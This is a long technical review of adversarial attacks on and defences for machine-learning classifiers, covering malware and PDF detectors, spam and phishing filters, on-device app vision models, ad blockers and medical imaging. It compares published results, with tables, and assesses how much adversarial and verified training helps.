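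Feature attacks can also make a classifier look stronger than it is, by staying too close to the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how far two attacks moved Windows malware in feature space. One unit was the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless program. PGD moved the malware 0.02 units on average, while AIMED, an attack that edits the program itself and checks that it still works, moved it 42 units.

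### Training on unrealistic examples

AIMED takes about 45 seconds to generate each realistic example, while PGD takes 0.002 seconds to generate one that may not match any real file. Developers would therefore like to train on PGD's examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether this works on three tasks. The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack after three kinds of training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
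|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For the tweets, the unrealistic examples had swapped characters, as in "pKorly" for "poorly", while the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. Training on the unrealistic examples gave some protection against the realistic attack for tweets, complete protection for botnet traffic and almost none for malware. Producing four times as many of these examples didn't improve protection for tweets or malware.

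Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unrealistic examples help when they move inputs in the same direction as real attacks and about as far. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.88 for the botnet data and 0.39 for malware. Direction alone doesn't explain the gains, because the tweets scored 0.92 but their classifier gained much less than the botnet detector. The character swaps also clustered in a few regions, while the synonyms spread along the whole decision boundary.

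The perfect botnet score may partly reflect gradient masking, since the researchers tested it only with gradient-based attacks. The malware result comes from a random forest (a large set of decision trees). Random forests have no gradients, so the researchers had to run PGD on a separate neural network. This may partly explain why the examples PGD produced were of so little use.

### Adversarial training on whole programs

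Some detectors read a program's bytes directly instead of using extracted features. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained one such network, MalConv, on altered Windows programs that still worked. They then attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. One attack moves blocks of code, another replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the third appends bytes that never run. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

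| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on that attack | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves code | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Replaces instructions | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Appends bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the attacker had the weights and every altered file was a real program. But it comes from 100 malicious files, all 32-bit programs that the attack software could take apart.

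To compare the detectors on unaltered malware, Lucas and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless programs. The ordinary network then caught 96.1% of the malware, and the one trained on all three attacks caught 91.2%. Adversarial training therefore more than doubled the share of unaltered malware that the detector missed, from 3.9% to 8.8%.

Training on random alterations of the same kinds as the attacks gave little protection. Training on random code moves lowered the code-moving attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on moves chosen with the network's gradients lowered it to 13%. Training on weak versions of an attack worked much better than training on random alterations. A network trained on files with up to 1% extra bytes also became more resistant to attacks that added 5%.

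Lucas and colleagues also tried other alterations, such as renaming or adding file sections. The network trained on all three attacks was 49% accurate on files altered in these ways, compared with 23% for the original network. The training therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker who can choose the method would still get about half of the files through.

Training in the 2023 study needed more than 140 parallel workers, and one pass through the data took between one and ten days. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues dropped the requirement that the altered programs still work. Their method, GreedyBlock, changes the bytes that most influence the network and is designed to resemble the real attacks. On average it used 91% less computation than the earlier training and produced more robust networks.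 The best of these kept the strongest attack's success rate below 20% while catching over 95% of unaltered malware at the same 0.1% false-positive rate.

Unrealistic examples worked very well here, although they failed on Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware. Both results make sense if the benefit depends on how closely the examples imitate real attacks. An earlier version of the method, whose examples imitated real attacks less closely, lowered the three attacks' success by only 16% to 36% and cut detection of unaltered malware to about 86%.

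### Android apps and the need for a limit

Adversarial training can make a malware classifier flag so many harmless files that it becomes useless. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Grosse and colleagues in which training an Android malware classifier on adversarial examples raised its false-positive rate to 67%, so it flagged about two thirds of harmless apps. They also cite a similar attempt on PDFs, where the rate reached 85%.

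Chen and colleagues blame training without a proper limit on the changes, since freely altered malware can end up with almost the same features as a harmless file. Lucas and colleagues saw the same thing on Windows. Detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 96% to 17% when they included attacks that appended up to 5% extra bytes in the training.

Other research supports adversarial training when developers adapt it to the domain. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied the min-max objective to yes-or-no features, allowing only changes that keep the program working. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences against twelve attacks and found that adversarial training was the only defence borrowed from image classification that worked well.

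### Provable limits for PDF malware

Chen and colleagues based their perturbation set on the structure of a PDF, which is a tree of objects with branches under its root for pages, metadata, actions to run on opening and so on. Their classifier reads 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the tree contains a particular path. It has two hidden layers of 200 units and about 740,000 weights, so it would fit easily on a phone.

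They measure the distance between two PDFs by the number of branches under the root that differ. At distance one, the attacker may change anything within a single branch. This affects at most four features in the metadata branch, but up to 1,195 in the pages branch. A limit on the number of changed features would have to be 1,195 to cover the pages branch, but that would also allow changes throughout the document.

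Two main properties use this distance. The insertion property requires that a malicious PDF stays classified as malicious whatever the attacker adds within any one branch. The deletion property requires the same whatever the attacker removes within one branch. Each property covers more changes than real attackers can make, since many of the deletions would disable the malware.

The training loss is the ordinary loss plus an upper bound on the worst loss within the property. The bound comes from symbolic interval analysis, a tighter variant of interval bound propagation that tracks how each value depends on the input. The last four columns of the table give certified accuracy on malicious test PDFs.

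| Classifier | False positives | Delete in one branch | Insert in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
| Verified training, one branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| The same, plus insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |
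| Monotonic trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |

The network given verified training on one-branch changes had an overall accuracy of 99.74%, compared with 99.95% for the ordinary network. Its false-positive rate was eight times as high, but that ratio is rough because it compares about 15 wrongly flagged files with two, out of 2,698 harmless files in the test set. Guaranteeing detection after insertion anywhere raised the false-positive rate to nearly 2%, which is too high for a filter that checks every document someone opens.

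The adversarially trained network has no certified accuracy against insertion, yet a gradient attack confined to one branch fooled it on only 15.4% of the PDFs. When the same attack could insert anywhere, its success rate fell to 5.3%. Any insertion allowed in the one branch was also allowed in the second test, so the attack must have missed some successful evasions there.

### Attackers who ignore the PDF properties

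A real attacker can make changes in many branches at once, so Chen and colleagues also tested the network trained on one-branch insertion and deletion against attacks that the properties don't cover. A gradient attack with access to the weights and no limit on feature changes fooled the ordinary network on every PDF within 19 changes. The verified network still classified 7.38% of the PDFs correctly after 200,000 steps. That gain is small, and many of these feature changes don't correspond to working malware, as the broken PDFs showed.

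They also attacked with real PDFs, running each altered file in an isolated test system to check that it was still malicious. This attack eventually got every file past both networks, but the last PDF needed 475 feature changes to get past the verified network, compared with 133 for the ordinary one. Evading the verified network took up to 21 times as many edits to the file.

An attack designed for monotonic trees, in which adding features never makes a PDF look safer, succeeded on every file within ten feature changes. The attack designed for the verified network needed at least 263 changes to fool it even once. The network also trained for insertion anywhere still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of attack. Chen and colleagues say the attack had become stuck and needed improvement, so 44% probably overstates the network's robustness.

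In these tests, the attackers who edited real files could see the classifier's scores but not its weights. Someone who has copied the model from a device might therefore need fewer edits than those attackers did.

The properties apply only to changes made to malicious files, so an attacker can avoid them by adding malicious code to a harmless PDF. The network trained on one-branch changes caught none of the 250 PDFs made this way, while the network also trained on insertion anywhere caught 50.8%.

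### Properties that hold for every input

The PDF certificates cover only the test files, so an attacker can look for a different file that lacks one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers to satisfy rules that hold for every possible input. One such rule is monotonicity. For a classifier with suspicion score F and a feature j:

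for all x and x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′)

The proof of this rule doesn't rely on a test set. The rule covers every possible list of features x, including the features of anything an attacker writes next year. The researchers use a solver to check that a classifier obeys the rule.

Monotonicity prevents an attacker from lowering the score by adding more of a suspicious feature. The study defines four other properties:

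- Stability: changing one chosen feature by any amount moves the score by no more than a fixed limit.
- High confidence: if the classifier is at least 98% sure that an item is malicious, changing any one cheap feature can't reverse the answer.
- Redundancy: to reverse such a confident answer, the attacker has to change cheap features from more than one group.
- Small neighbourhood: small changes to all the features together move the score only slightly.

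The classifier is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Training alternates between improving accuracy and repairing violations of a required property. For example, websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency often run many background tasks, so a classifier that detects them should never give a site a lower score for running more tasks. If a solver finds that a site with three tasks scores lower than the same site with one, it returns the pair as a counterexample, and training continues with the added constraint that the first score can't be below the second. This repeats until the solver proves that no violation remains.

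The table shows the results for a classifier of Twitter spam accounts, which uses 15 features such as account age and number of followers.

| Property enforced | Spam accounts caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard boosted trees) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
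| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

With all five properties enforced, the classifier missed 18.4% of spam accounts instead of 13%, at nearly the same false-positive rate. On the mining websites, enforcing any one property did not reduce accuracy, but enforcing four together raised the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training on the Twitter accounts took a median of 29 hours, compared with about a minute for standard trees.

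Chen and colleagues also adversarially trained neural networks to satisfy the same properties. PGD found violations in most of them, so the properties did not hold for every input.

A global property limits what an attacker gains by changing an item, but it doesn't ensure that the classifier catches the unchanged item. If a new kind of spam account already looks harmless, the attacker doesn't need to change it. Strict properties can also make such misses more common. In an earlier study cited in Chen and colleagues' PDF paper, a monotonic detector caught only 62% of malware in a time-ordered test on more than 1.1 million programs.

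### Making evasion expensive

Some features cost an attacker far more to change than others. Chen and colleagues found that Twitter accounts with names of up to four characters sold for an average of $1,598 on an underground forum, while those with longer names sold for $298. A classifier that relies on features that are expensive to change may be worth having even if a determined attacker can still fool it.

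*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) built such costs into the training of decision trees, which security products use widely. The developer estimates how far an attacker could easily raise or lower each feature. Suppose an attacker can raise a feature by up to 5 but can't lower it, and the algorithm is considering a split at 10. The attacker could then put malicious items with values between 5 and 10 on either side of the split. The algorithm assumes that these items end up on whichever side does the most harm, and picks the split that best separates the classes under that assumption.

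For links posted by Twitter spammers, evading the best of 19 such models took 10.6 times as much effort as evading ordinary trees. The attacker in this test knew the whole model and used a solver to find the easiest evasion, so no other search could have found an easier one. But effort was measured in units that the researchers assigned, and the gain could be much smaller if real attackers find some features easier to change than the researchers assumed. Training against larger feature changes generally lowered accuracy and raised false positives, and didn't always add robustness.

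### A phishing filter on users' machines

The studies above trained only laboratory models. Google's phishing filter ships with the Chrome browser and runs on the user's own computer. In 2016, when Chrome had over a billion users, Liang, Su and colleagues recovered the filter's model from the browser (*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*).

The filter was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from a page's address, structure and words. Google had hidden the feature names with a cryptographic hash, a one-way scrambling. The researchers still fully recovered 84.8% of the 2,130 scoring rules. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all of them got past the filter.

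When a page got a high score, Chrome asked Google's servers to check its address instead of blocking the page on the score alone. The servers could examine the page more thoroughly, so a page that fooled the filter on the user's machine also avoided that closer check.

By 2023, Chrome had added a second classifier, which uses a screenshot of the page. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a 3.05 MB convolutional network that runs on 8-bit integers and takes an image of only 48 by 48 pixels as input. It outputs 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for different types of phishing, which probably correspond to commonly imitated websites.

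The newer network was no harder to evade. Miao and colleagues extracted it, converted it into a form that let them compute gradients, and altered 135 real phishing pages that it had caught. All 135 then evaded detection and still looked much like the sites they imitated. The browser also still included the older filter, and the 2016 method still worked on it.

Miao and colleagues then added two lightweight defences to the image classifier, and it again caught most of the altered pages. This is encouraging, but those pages were made to fool the old version, and catching them is easier than withstanding an attacker who has the new version's weights.

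Laboratory results on phishing are mixed. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) attacked classifiers that judge a page by its web address alone. They used new addresses that anyone could register, and adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate by only 6%. Two live services, Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, also failed to detect the addresses. Web addresses may be especially hard to defend because an attacker can choose almost any unused name.

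Classifiers that examine the whole website can do better against low-effort attacks. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that easy, realistic changes lowered detection by 3% to 10%, and some detectors showed no significant loss. The Chrome results, where every altered page evaded detection, are a better guide to what happens when the attacker has the model.

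## How well do the vision models in phones and apps hold up?

Researchers have fooled most of the app vision models they tested, though often on only a minority of the images. They didn't identify any of these models as adversarially trained. Laboratory tests on medical images suggest that adversarial training would help but would reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

### Models taken from Android apps

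Many app developers use transfer learning, which means taking a public network that already recognises everyday objects and retraining its last layers for a new task. An attacker can often identify the public network and use it as a substitute for the app's own model.

For *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) searched 62,822 Android apps, found 267 models, and attacked ten that developers had adapted from MobileNets. For each model, they collected ten pictures from the internet and altered them using the matching public network. Averaged over 11 attack methods, the altered pictures fooled the models 23% of the time, compared with 7% when the researchers used a randomly chosen public network. They describe all ten apps as successfully attacked, meaning that at least one picture fooled each model.

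Attack success ranged from 4% against a model that judges whether fruit has gone bad to 57% against one that identifies skin cancers. The skin-cancer model was almost identical to the public model it was based on, while the fruit model had changed a great deal from its own. But the 57% is probably too high. Ten of the 11 attacks built on a random network scored exactly three out of ten against the skin-cancer model, which suggests that the model also got three of the unaltered pictures wrong.

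Huang and colleagues advise developers to make their models as different as possible from public models. This may hinder an attacker who has only the public model, but it won't stop one who computes gradients from the app's own model.

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) built a closer substitute for each app by retraining the public network on similar images. Of 63,112 apps, 394 contained models in the format they studied, and 53 of those used transfer learning from a known public network. The attack succeeded on 38 of the 53, including apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs. Huang and Chen attribute the 15 failures to missing lists of class names and a shortage of suitable training images, so the failures don't show that those models were robust.

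An app counted as fooled if it misclassified altered images of a chosen class and people didn't notice the change. It might still have classified many other altered images correctly. When Huang and Chen tried the same method on their own MobileNetV2 classifiers, it fooled them on 72% to 78% of traffic-sign images but only 14% to 24% of images of everyday objects.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, attacked the apps' models directly. Their tool converts a model into a form that supports gradients, and they used it on 100 commercial models with 20 images each. They flagged a model as vulnerable if the attack made it fail on more than 60% of its test cases. They flagged 56 models with a perturbation limit of 8, presumably in brightness levels out of 255, and 78 with a limit of 16.

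Only 11 of the 100 models were image classifiers, though. Another 54 changed the style of a photograph, and for these a failure meant the output looked very different from the usual one. The overall figure therefore gives little information about classifiers.

The published version of the tool is *TIM* (2024). The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues reports that it found potential vulnerabilities in 47% of the commercial apps tested, and their table gives the sample as 1,250 apps. But the abstract of *TIM* describes 100 models. The review also reports that another tool, DeMistify, reused the models from exactly 1,250 apps, so the table may list that number in the wrong row. The 47% is more likely to refer to about 100 models than to 1,250 apps.

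### Why the success rates can't be compared

The studies differ in what they tested, what the attacker had access to and what they counted as success. The table includes *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021), which trained substitute models to imitate the ones inside the apps.

| Study | Sample | Attack built on | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10 models, 10 images each | matching public network | share of altered images misclassified | 23% on average |
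| *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* | 10 apps | imitation of the app's model | average success rate | 66.6% |
| Huang and Chen | 53 apps using transfer learning | retrained public network | apps fooled | 38 of 53 |
| Wu and colleagues | 100 models, 20 images each | the model itself | models with more than 60% failures | 56 of 100 at a limit of 8 |

If an attack fools a classifier on half of the images, Huang, Hu and Chen would report a 50% success rate and count the app as successfully attacked, but Wu and colleagues would not flag the model, because 50% is below their threshold. They would not have flagged any of the ten models in the 2021 study on its average score either, since the highest was 57%.

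The attacker's access matters just as much. Zhou and colleagues fooled app classifiers far more often using the models' own gradients than by transferring attacks from other models. The 23% in the 2021 study is therefore a poor guide to how the same models would perform against an attacker who has their weights.

None of the samples represents phone apps in general. Huang and Chen could attack only apps whose models they could trace to a public model. Their attacks succeeded on 72% of those apps, or about 10% of the 394 apps in which they found models. They never attacked most of the remaining apps, so the true share of vulnerable apps could be anywhere above 10%.

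The largest gap is Google's standard models for finding faces, barcodes and text. Huang and Chen left these out, and 280 of the 394 apps used only these. If one of these models is fragile, a single attack could affect hundreds of apps, and Google could help protect those apps by making the model more robust.

### Has any shipped vision model had adversarial training?

The app studies provide no evidence that any shipped vision model has had adversarial training. But they weren't designed to detect it, and a developer can train a model this way without announcing it.

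The attack results suggest that adversarial training was at least uncommon among the models tested. The largest limit Zhou and colleagues used was an ℓ2 distance of 1.0. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size would move each value by about two thirds of one brightness step. A network with effective adversarial training should keep a good part of its accuracy against a change that small, but all nine classifiers they attacked lost nearly all of theirs.

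Transfer learning may also explain why robust models are rare in apps. A developer who starts from an ordinary public MobileNet and retrains only the last layers keeps the fragile features in the earlier layers. To make the model robust, the developer would have to retrain much more of the network or start from a public network that is already robust.

### Ad blockers that look at the page

Most ad blockers recognise ads by web addresses and page code, which publishers can disguise. A perceptual ad blocker instead looks at what appears on the screen. It runs in the user's browser, so the publisher whose ads it hides can download the classifier and study it.

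In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) tested seven visual ad detectors, ranging from simple image matching to neural networks, and created content that fooled all of them. One detector examined screenshots of whole pages, and they made a single faint pattern that hid all the ads from it on 20 test pages. Those pages came from websites they hadn't used to design the pattern. They also tricked the detector into hiding another user's ordinary Facebook post.

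Publishers can also benefit from false detections. If the blocker hides a harmless element that looks nothing like an ad to a person, the page can detect that it is gone and ask the visitor to turn the blocker off. Tramèr and colleagues designed a page footer that triggered false detections on 19 of the 20 pages. About 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites already used some kind of bait element to detect ad blockers.

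The researchers described visual ad blocking as "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers", because the publisher can take its time preparing an attack while the blocker has to decide almost immediately. They thought existing defences either failed against better attacks or worked only in limited settings, though they allowed that machine learning might one day match human perception.

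One of the detectors they fooled belonged to Percival, an ad blocker built into the browser. *Percival* (2019) cites their attack and two papers on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, so the ad blocker's developers evidently knew that adversarial training was a possible remedy.

Adversarial training wouldn't slow the blocker down, but how much it would help depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a robustly trained blocker withstands attacks on 70% of images. An ad network has to show the specific ads its customers paid for, so the blocker would still catch most of them. A publisher who only wants to detect the blocker can try many harmless elements offline and needs just one that works. The publisher can then show that element to every visitor, so 70% robust accuracy would barely hinder detection.

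### Medical images

Laboratory tests on medical images are closer to what some apps do. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) includes experiments on photographs of the retina, used to detect diabetic eye disease, and on close-up images of skin lesions. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy after ordinary training and after PGD training, both on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack that uses the network's weights.

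| Task | Ordinary, clean | PGD-trained, clean | Ordinary, 4/255 | PGD-trained, 4/255 | PGD-trained, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, two classes | 71.3% | 58.8% | 1.7% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Eye disease, four classes | 50.0% | 46.7% | 0.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Skin lesions, two classes | 64.9% | 61.2% | 12.5% | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Skin lesions, three classes | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.8% | 36.8% | 22.4% |

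PGD training clearly made the networks harder to fool, but they were poor classifiers to begin with. On a two-class task, always choosing the more common class is right at least half the time. The robust eye classifier beat that baseline by at most nine percentage points on clean images and by at most three under attack at 4/255. It was trained on only 960 photographs, which may be too few to learn a robust way of recognising the disease.

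The best training method also depended on the size of the attack. HAT, a variant of adversarial training, reached 68.6% clean accuracy on the two-class skin task, higher than ordinary training. Under attack at 2/255, it scored 57.6%, compared with 55.6% for PGD training. At 8/255, it scored 25.7%, almost ten points less than PGD training. A developer who expects only very small changes might prefer HAT.

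The survey also measured how much having the weights helps an attacker against an undefended network. On the three-class skin task at 4/255, ResNet-18's accuracy was 50.4% under a PGD attack built on another network and 0.8% under one built with ResNet-18's own weights.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* reports more encouraging results for adversarially trained models tested with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common class.

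| Images | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| Organs in CT scans | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Attacks lowered accuracy by amounts ranging from about 6 points for the organs to almost 19 for the tissue slides. The pneumonia model did well for a robustly trained model, but it still got one answer in four wrong under attack, which is a lot for a diagnosis. These results show that a robust classifier is possible for some medical tasks, but a phone-sized network might do worse.

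### A doubtful result for MobileNet

One study appears to show that phone-sized networks can't be defended. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, trained five networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant from 224 by 224 pixel images. They used PGD training with ε = 2/255 and tested at 4/255. The last column of the table gives accuracy under the improved PGD attack from AutoAttack.

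| Network | Ordinary, clean | PGD-trained, clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack's PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.94% | 60.15% | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.55% | 70.15% | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% | 70.15% | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% | 46.52% | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.73% | 82.27% | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

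Neethunath and colleagues conclude that networks designed for efficiency are exceptionally difficult to defend, but their results don't support such a strong conclusion. Three of the PGD-trained networks were 15 to 34 points more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones. An attack may correct a few mistakes by accident, but not that many. Something probably went wrong in training or testing. For example, the networks may have been run with different settings on the clean and attacked images.

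EfficientNet-B2's clean accuracy of 46.52% is another warning, since always answering "benign" would score about 55% on this dataset. Results also differed widely between the two PGD attacks. ResNet-50 lost another 38 points under the stronger version, which may be a sign of masked gradients.

Testing at twice the training limit makes all the networks look less robust than they would at 2/255, but it doesn't explain why MobileNetV2 gave only one correct answer in 660. Li and colleagues trained and tested MobileNetV2 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and it came within about three points of ResNet-18. The dermatology study trained each network only once, so its MobileNetV2 may have been a failed run.

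ConvNeXt was by far the most robust network in the comparison, even though it filters each channel separately, as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 do. This counts against the researchers' suspicion that depthwise-separable convolutions make those two networks fragile. ConvNeXt's scores are also the most believable in the table, because they fall steadily as the attacks get stronger, as they should. They are good evidence that a modern convolutional network can learn this task robustly at 4/255. Finding out whether a MobileNet can do so would take another test, with training at the same limit and several runs.

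## What can the attacker still do against a robustly trained model?

An attacker who has the model file can search in private for an input that fools the model, change inputs in ways the training didn't cover, and reuse a successful input on every device that runs the same model. Robust accuracy doesn't measure any of this, because it is an average over test inputs for a single perturbation set.

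### Choosing among several inputs

The best distilled MobileNetV2 in Li and colleagues' experiments resisted AutoAttack on 50.86% of CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker with several images to choose from needs only one to work. If the model resists on a share r of inputs and the attacker has k independent candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − rᵏ

The chance that all five candidates fail is 0.5086⁵, or about 3.4%. The table gives the attacker's chance of success for three levels of resistance.

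| Model resists on | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.86% of inputs | 49% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% of inputs | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% of inputs | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that the candidates resemble the test images, that the attack is as strong as AutoAttack, and that the attacker accepts any wrong answer. The 50.86% also counts images that the model gets wrong without an attack as successes for the attacker. If the model classifies all five candidates correctly before the attack, each attack has a 61.9% chance of failing, and the chance that all five attacks fail rises to 9%.

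Whether the photographs succeed independently of one another matters more. Suppose the model resists 90% of altered photographs for half of all objects and 11.72% for the other half, which keeps the average at 50.86%. If the attacker's five photographs all show the same object, the chance that all five fail is (0.9⁵ + 0.1172⁵) / 2, or about 30%. Five nearly identical photographs would succeed or fail together, so the extra four would not improve the attacker's chances.

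The number of different inputs an attacker can try depends on the task. Someone who wants to pass off one forged identity card can photograph it from many angles, but the photos will be closely related, whereas a spammer can write thousands of different messages. The same robust accuracy can therefore give useful protection against the forger and almost none against the spammer.

The defender can't see failed attempts on the attacker's own copy, so these attempts never trigger a rule that locks an account after three failures. The attacker can also pick a candidate that the model misclassifies by a wide margin, so that small rounding differences between phones don't change the result.

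Adding randomness to the model doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tested a network with random layers, which can give different answers to the same input. The network stopped at most 5.19% of attacks on the first attempt, 1.23% after five attempts and 0.78% after ten, so repetition removed most of the little protection it gave. If the attempts had been independent, the network would have stopped fewer than one attack in a million after five, so the outcomes of repeated attempts were strongly related.

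### Larger changes and other norms

Robustness drops quickly beyond the perturbation limit used in training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 networks on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 and tested them with 20-step PGD at several limits.

| Network | Weights | No attack | 2/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 58.52% | 29.97% | 19.44% | 6.87% |
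| ResNetRS-152 | 86.8 million | 67.58% | 39.65% | 27.90% | 12.54% |
| ViT-Large | 304.3 million | 72.35% | 36.62% | 22.21% | 6.74% |

One extra brightness level cost MobileNetV2 more than ten points. At 5/255, a transformer with 87 times as many weights did no better.

An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes:

‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|

The usual ℓ1 limit of 12 on CIFAR-10 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained ResNet-18 networks against attacks in one norm and tested them against attacks in three. The table also includes three methods that train on several norms. MAX trains on the most harmful of the three attacks for each image, and E-AT alternates between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. RAMP (Jiang and Singh, 2024)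 also trains the network to give similar outputs under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
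| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

The last column shows the share of images on which the network withstands all three attacks. The standard ℓ∞ training scored 6.3%. A larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data, had the same weakness. Its robust accuracy was 65.6% under ℓ∞ attacks and 8.1% under ℓ1 attacks.

The drop depends on how large a change each norm allows. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a smaller average loss of 23.5 points for ten RobustBench models when only the worst norm counts. It also found that models trained on ℓ∞ were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

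### What it costs to train on several kinds of change

A developer can fix much of this weakness with a little more training. Croce and Hein trained the finished ℓ∞ networks for three more passes with E-AT, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy under all three attacks from 7.7% to 42.2%. Each pass took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for ordinary ℓ∞ training and 466 for MAX.

E-AT leaves out the ℓ2 attack because training against the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks largely covers it. If a linear classifier is correct throughout two regions, it is also correct at every point on a straight line between them. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ regions and the space between them cover every change up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.61, more than the 0.5 used in the test. The two regions alone cover every change only up to about 0.22. A deep network isn't linear, but the results in the table suggest that the argument holds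 approximately.

Some conflict between norms is unavoidable, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved for a simple statistical task. The earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones shows how this can happen. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the sign of their average. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 leaves the weak features alone and flips the strong one. Typical inputs then look like this:

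- Class +1 after the ℓ1 attack: the strong feature is −1 and the weak features average 0.03.
- Class −1 after the ℓ∞ attack: the strong feature is −1 and the weak features average 0.03.

The two inputs look the same but have different labels, so no classifier can get both right. The same is true with the classes swapped. A classifier can therefore withstand both attackers on only about half of the inputs, no better than if it always gave the same answer.

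The conflict also appears on real images, though it is less extreme. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh reached only 50% robust accuracy when training on three norms, partly because of gradient masking. They lowered accuracy further by mixing two kinds of change in one attack. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports only 18.23% accuracy under all three attacks, up from 15.86% for the best earlier method it tested.

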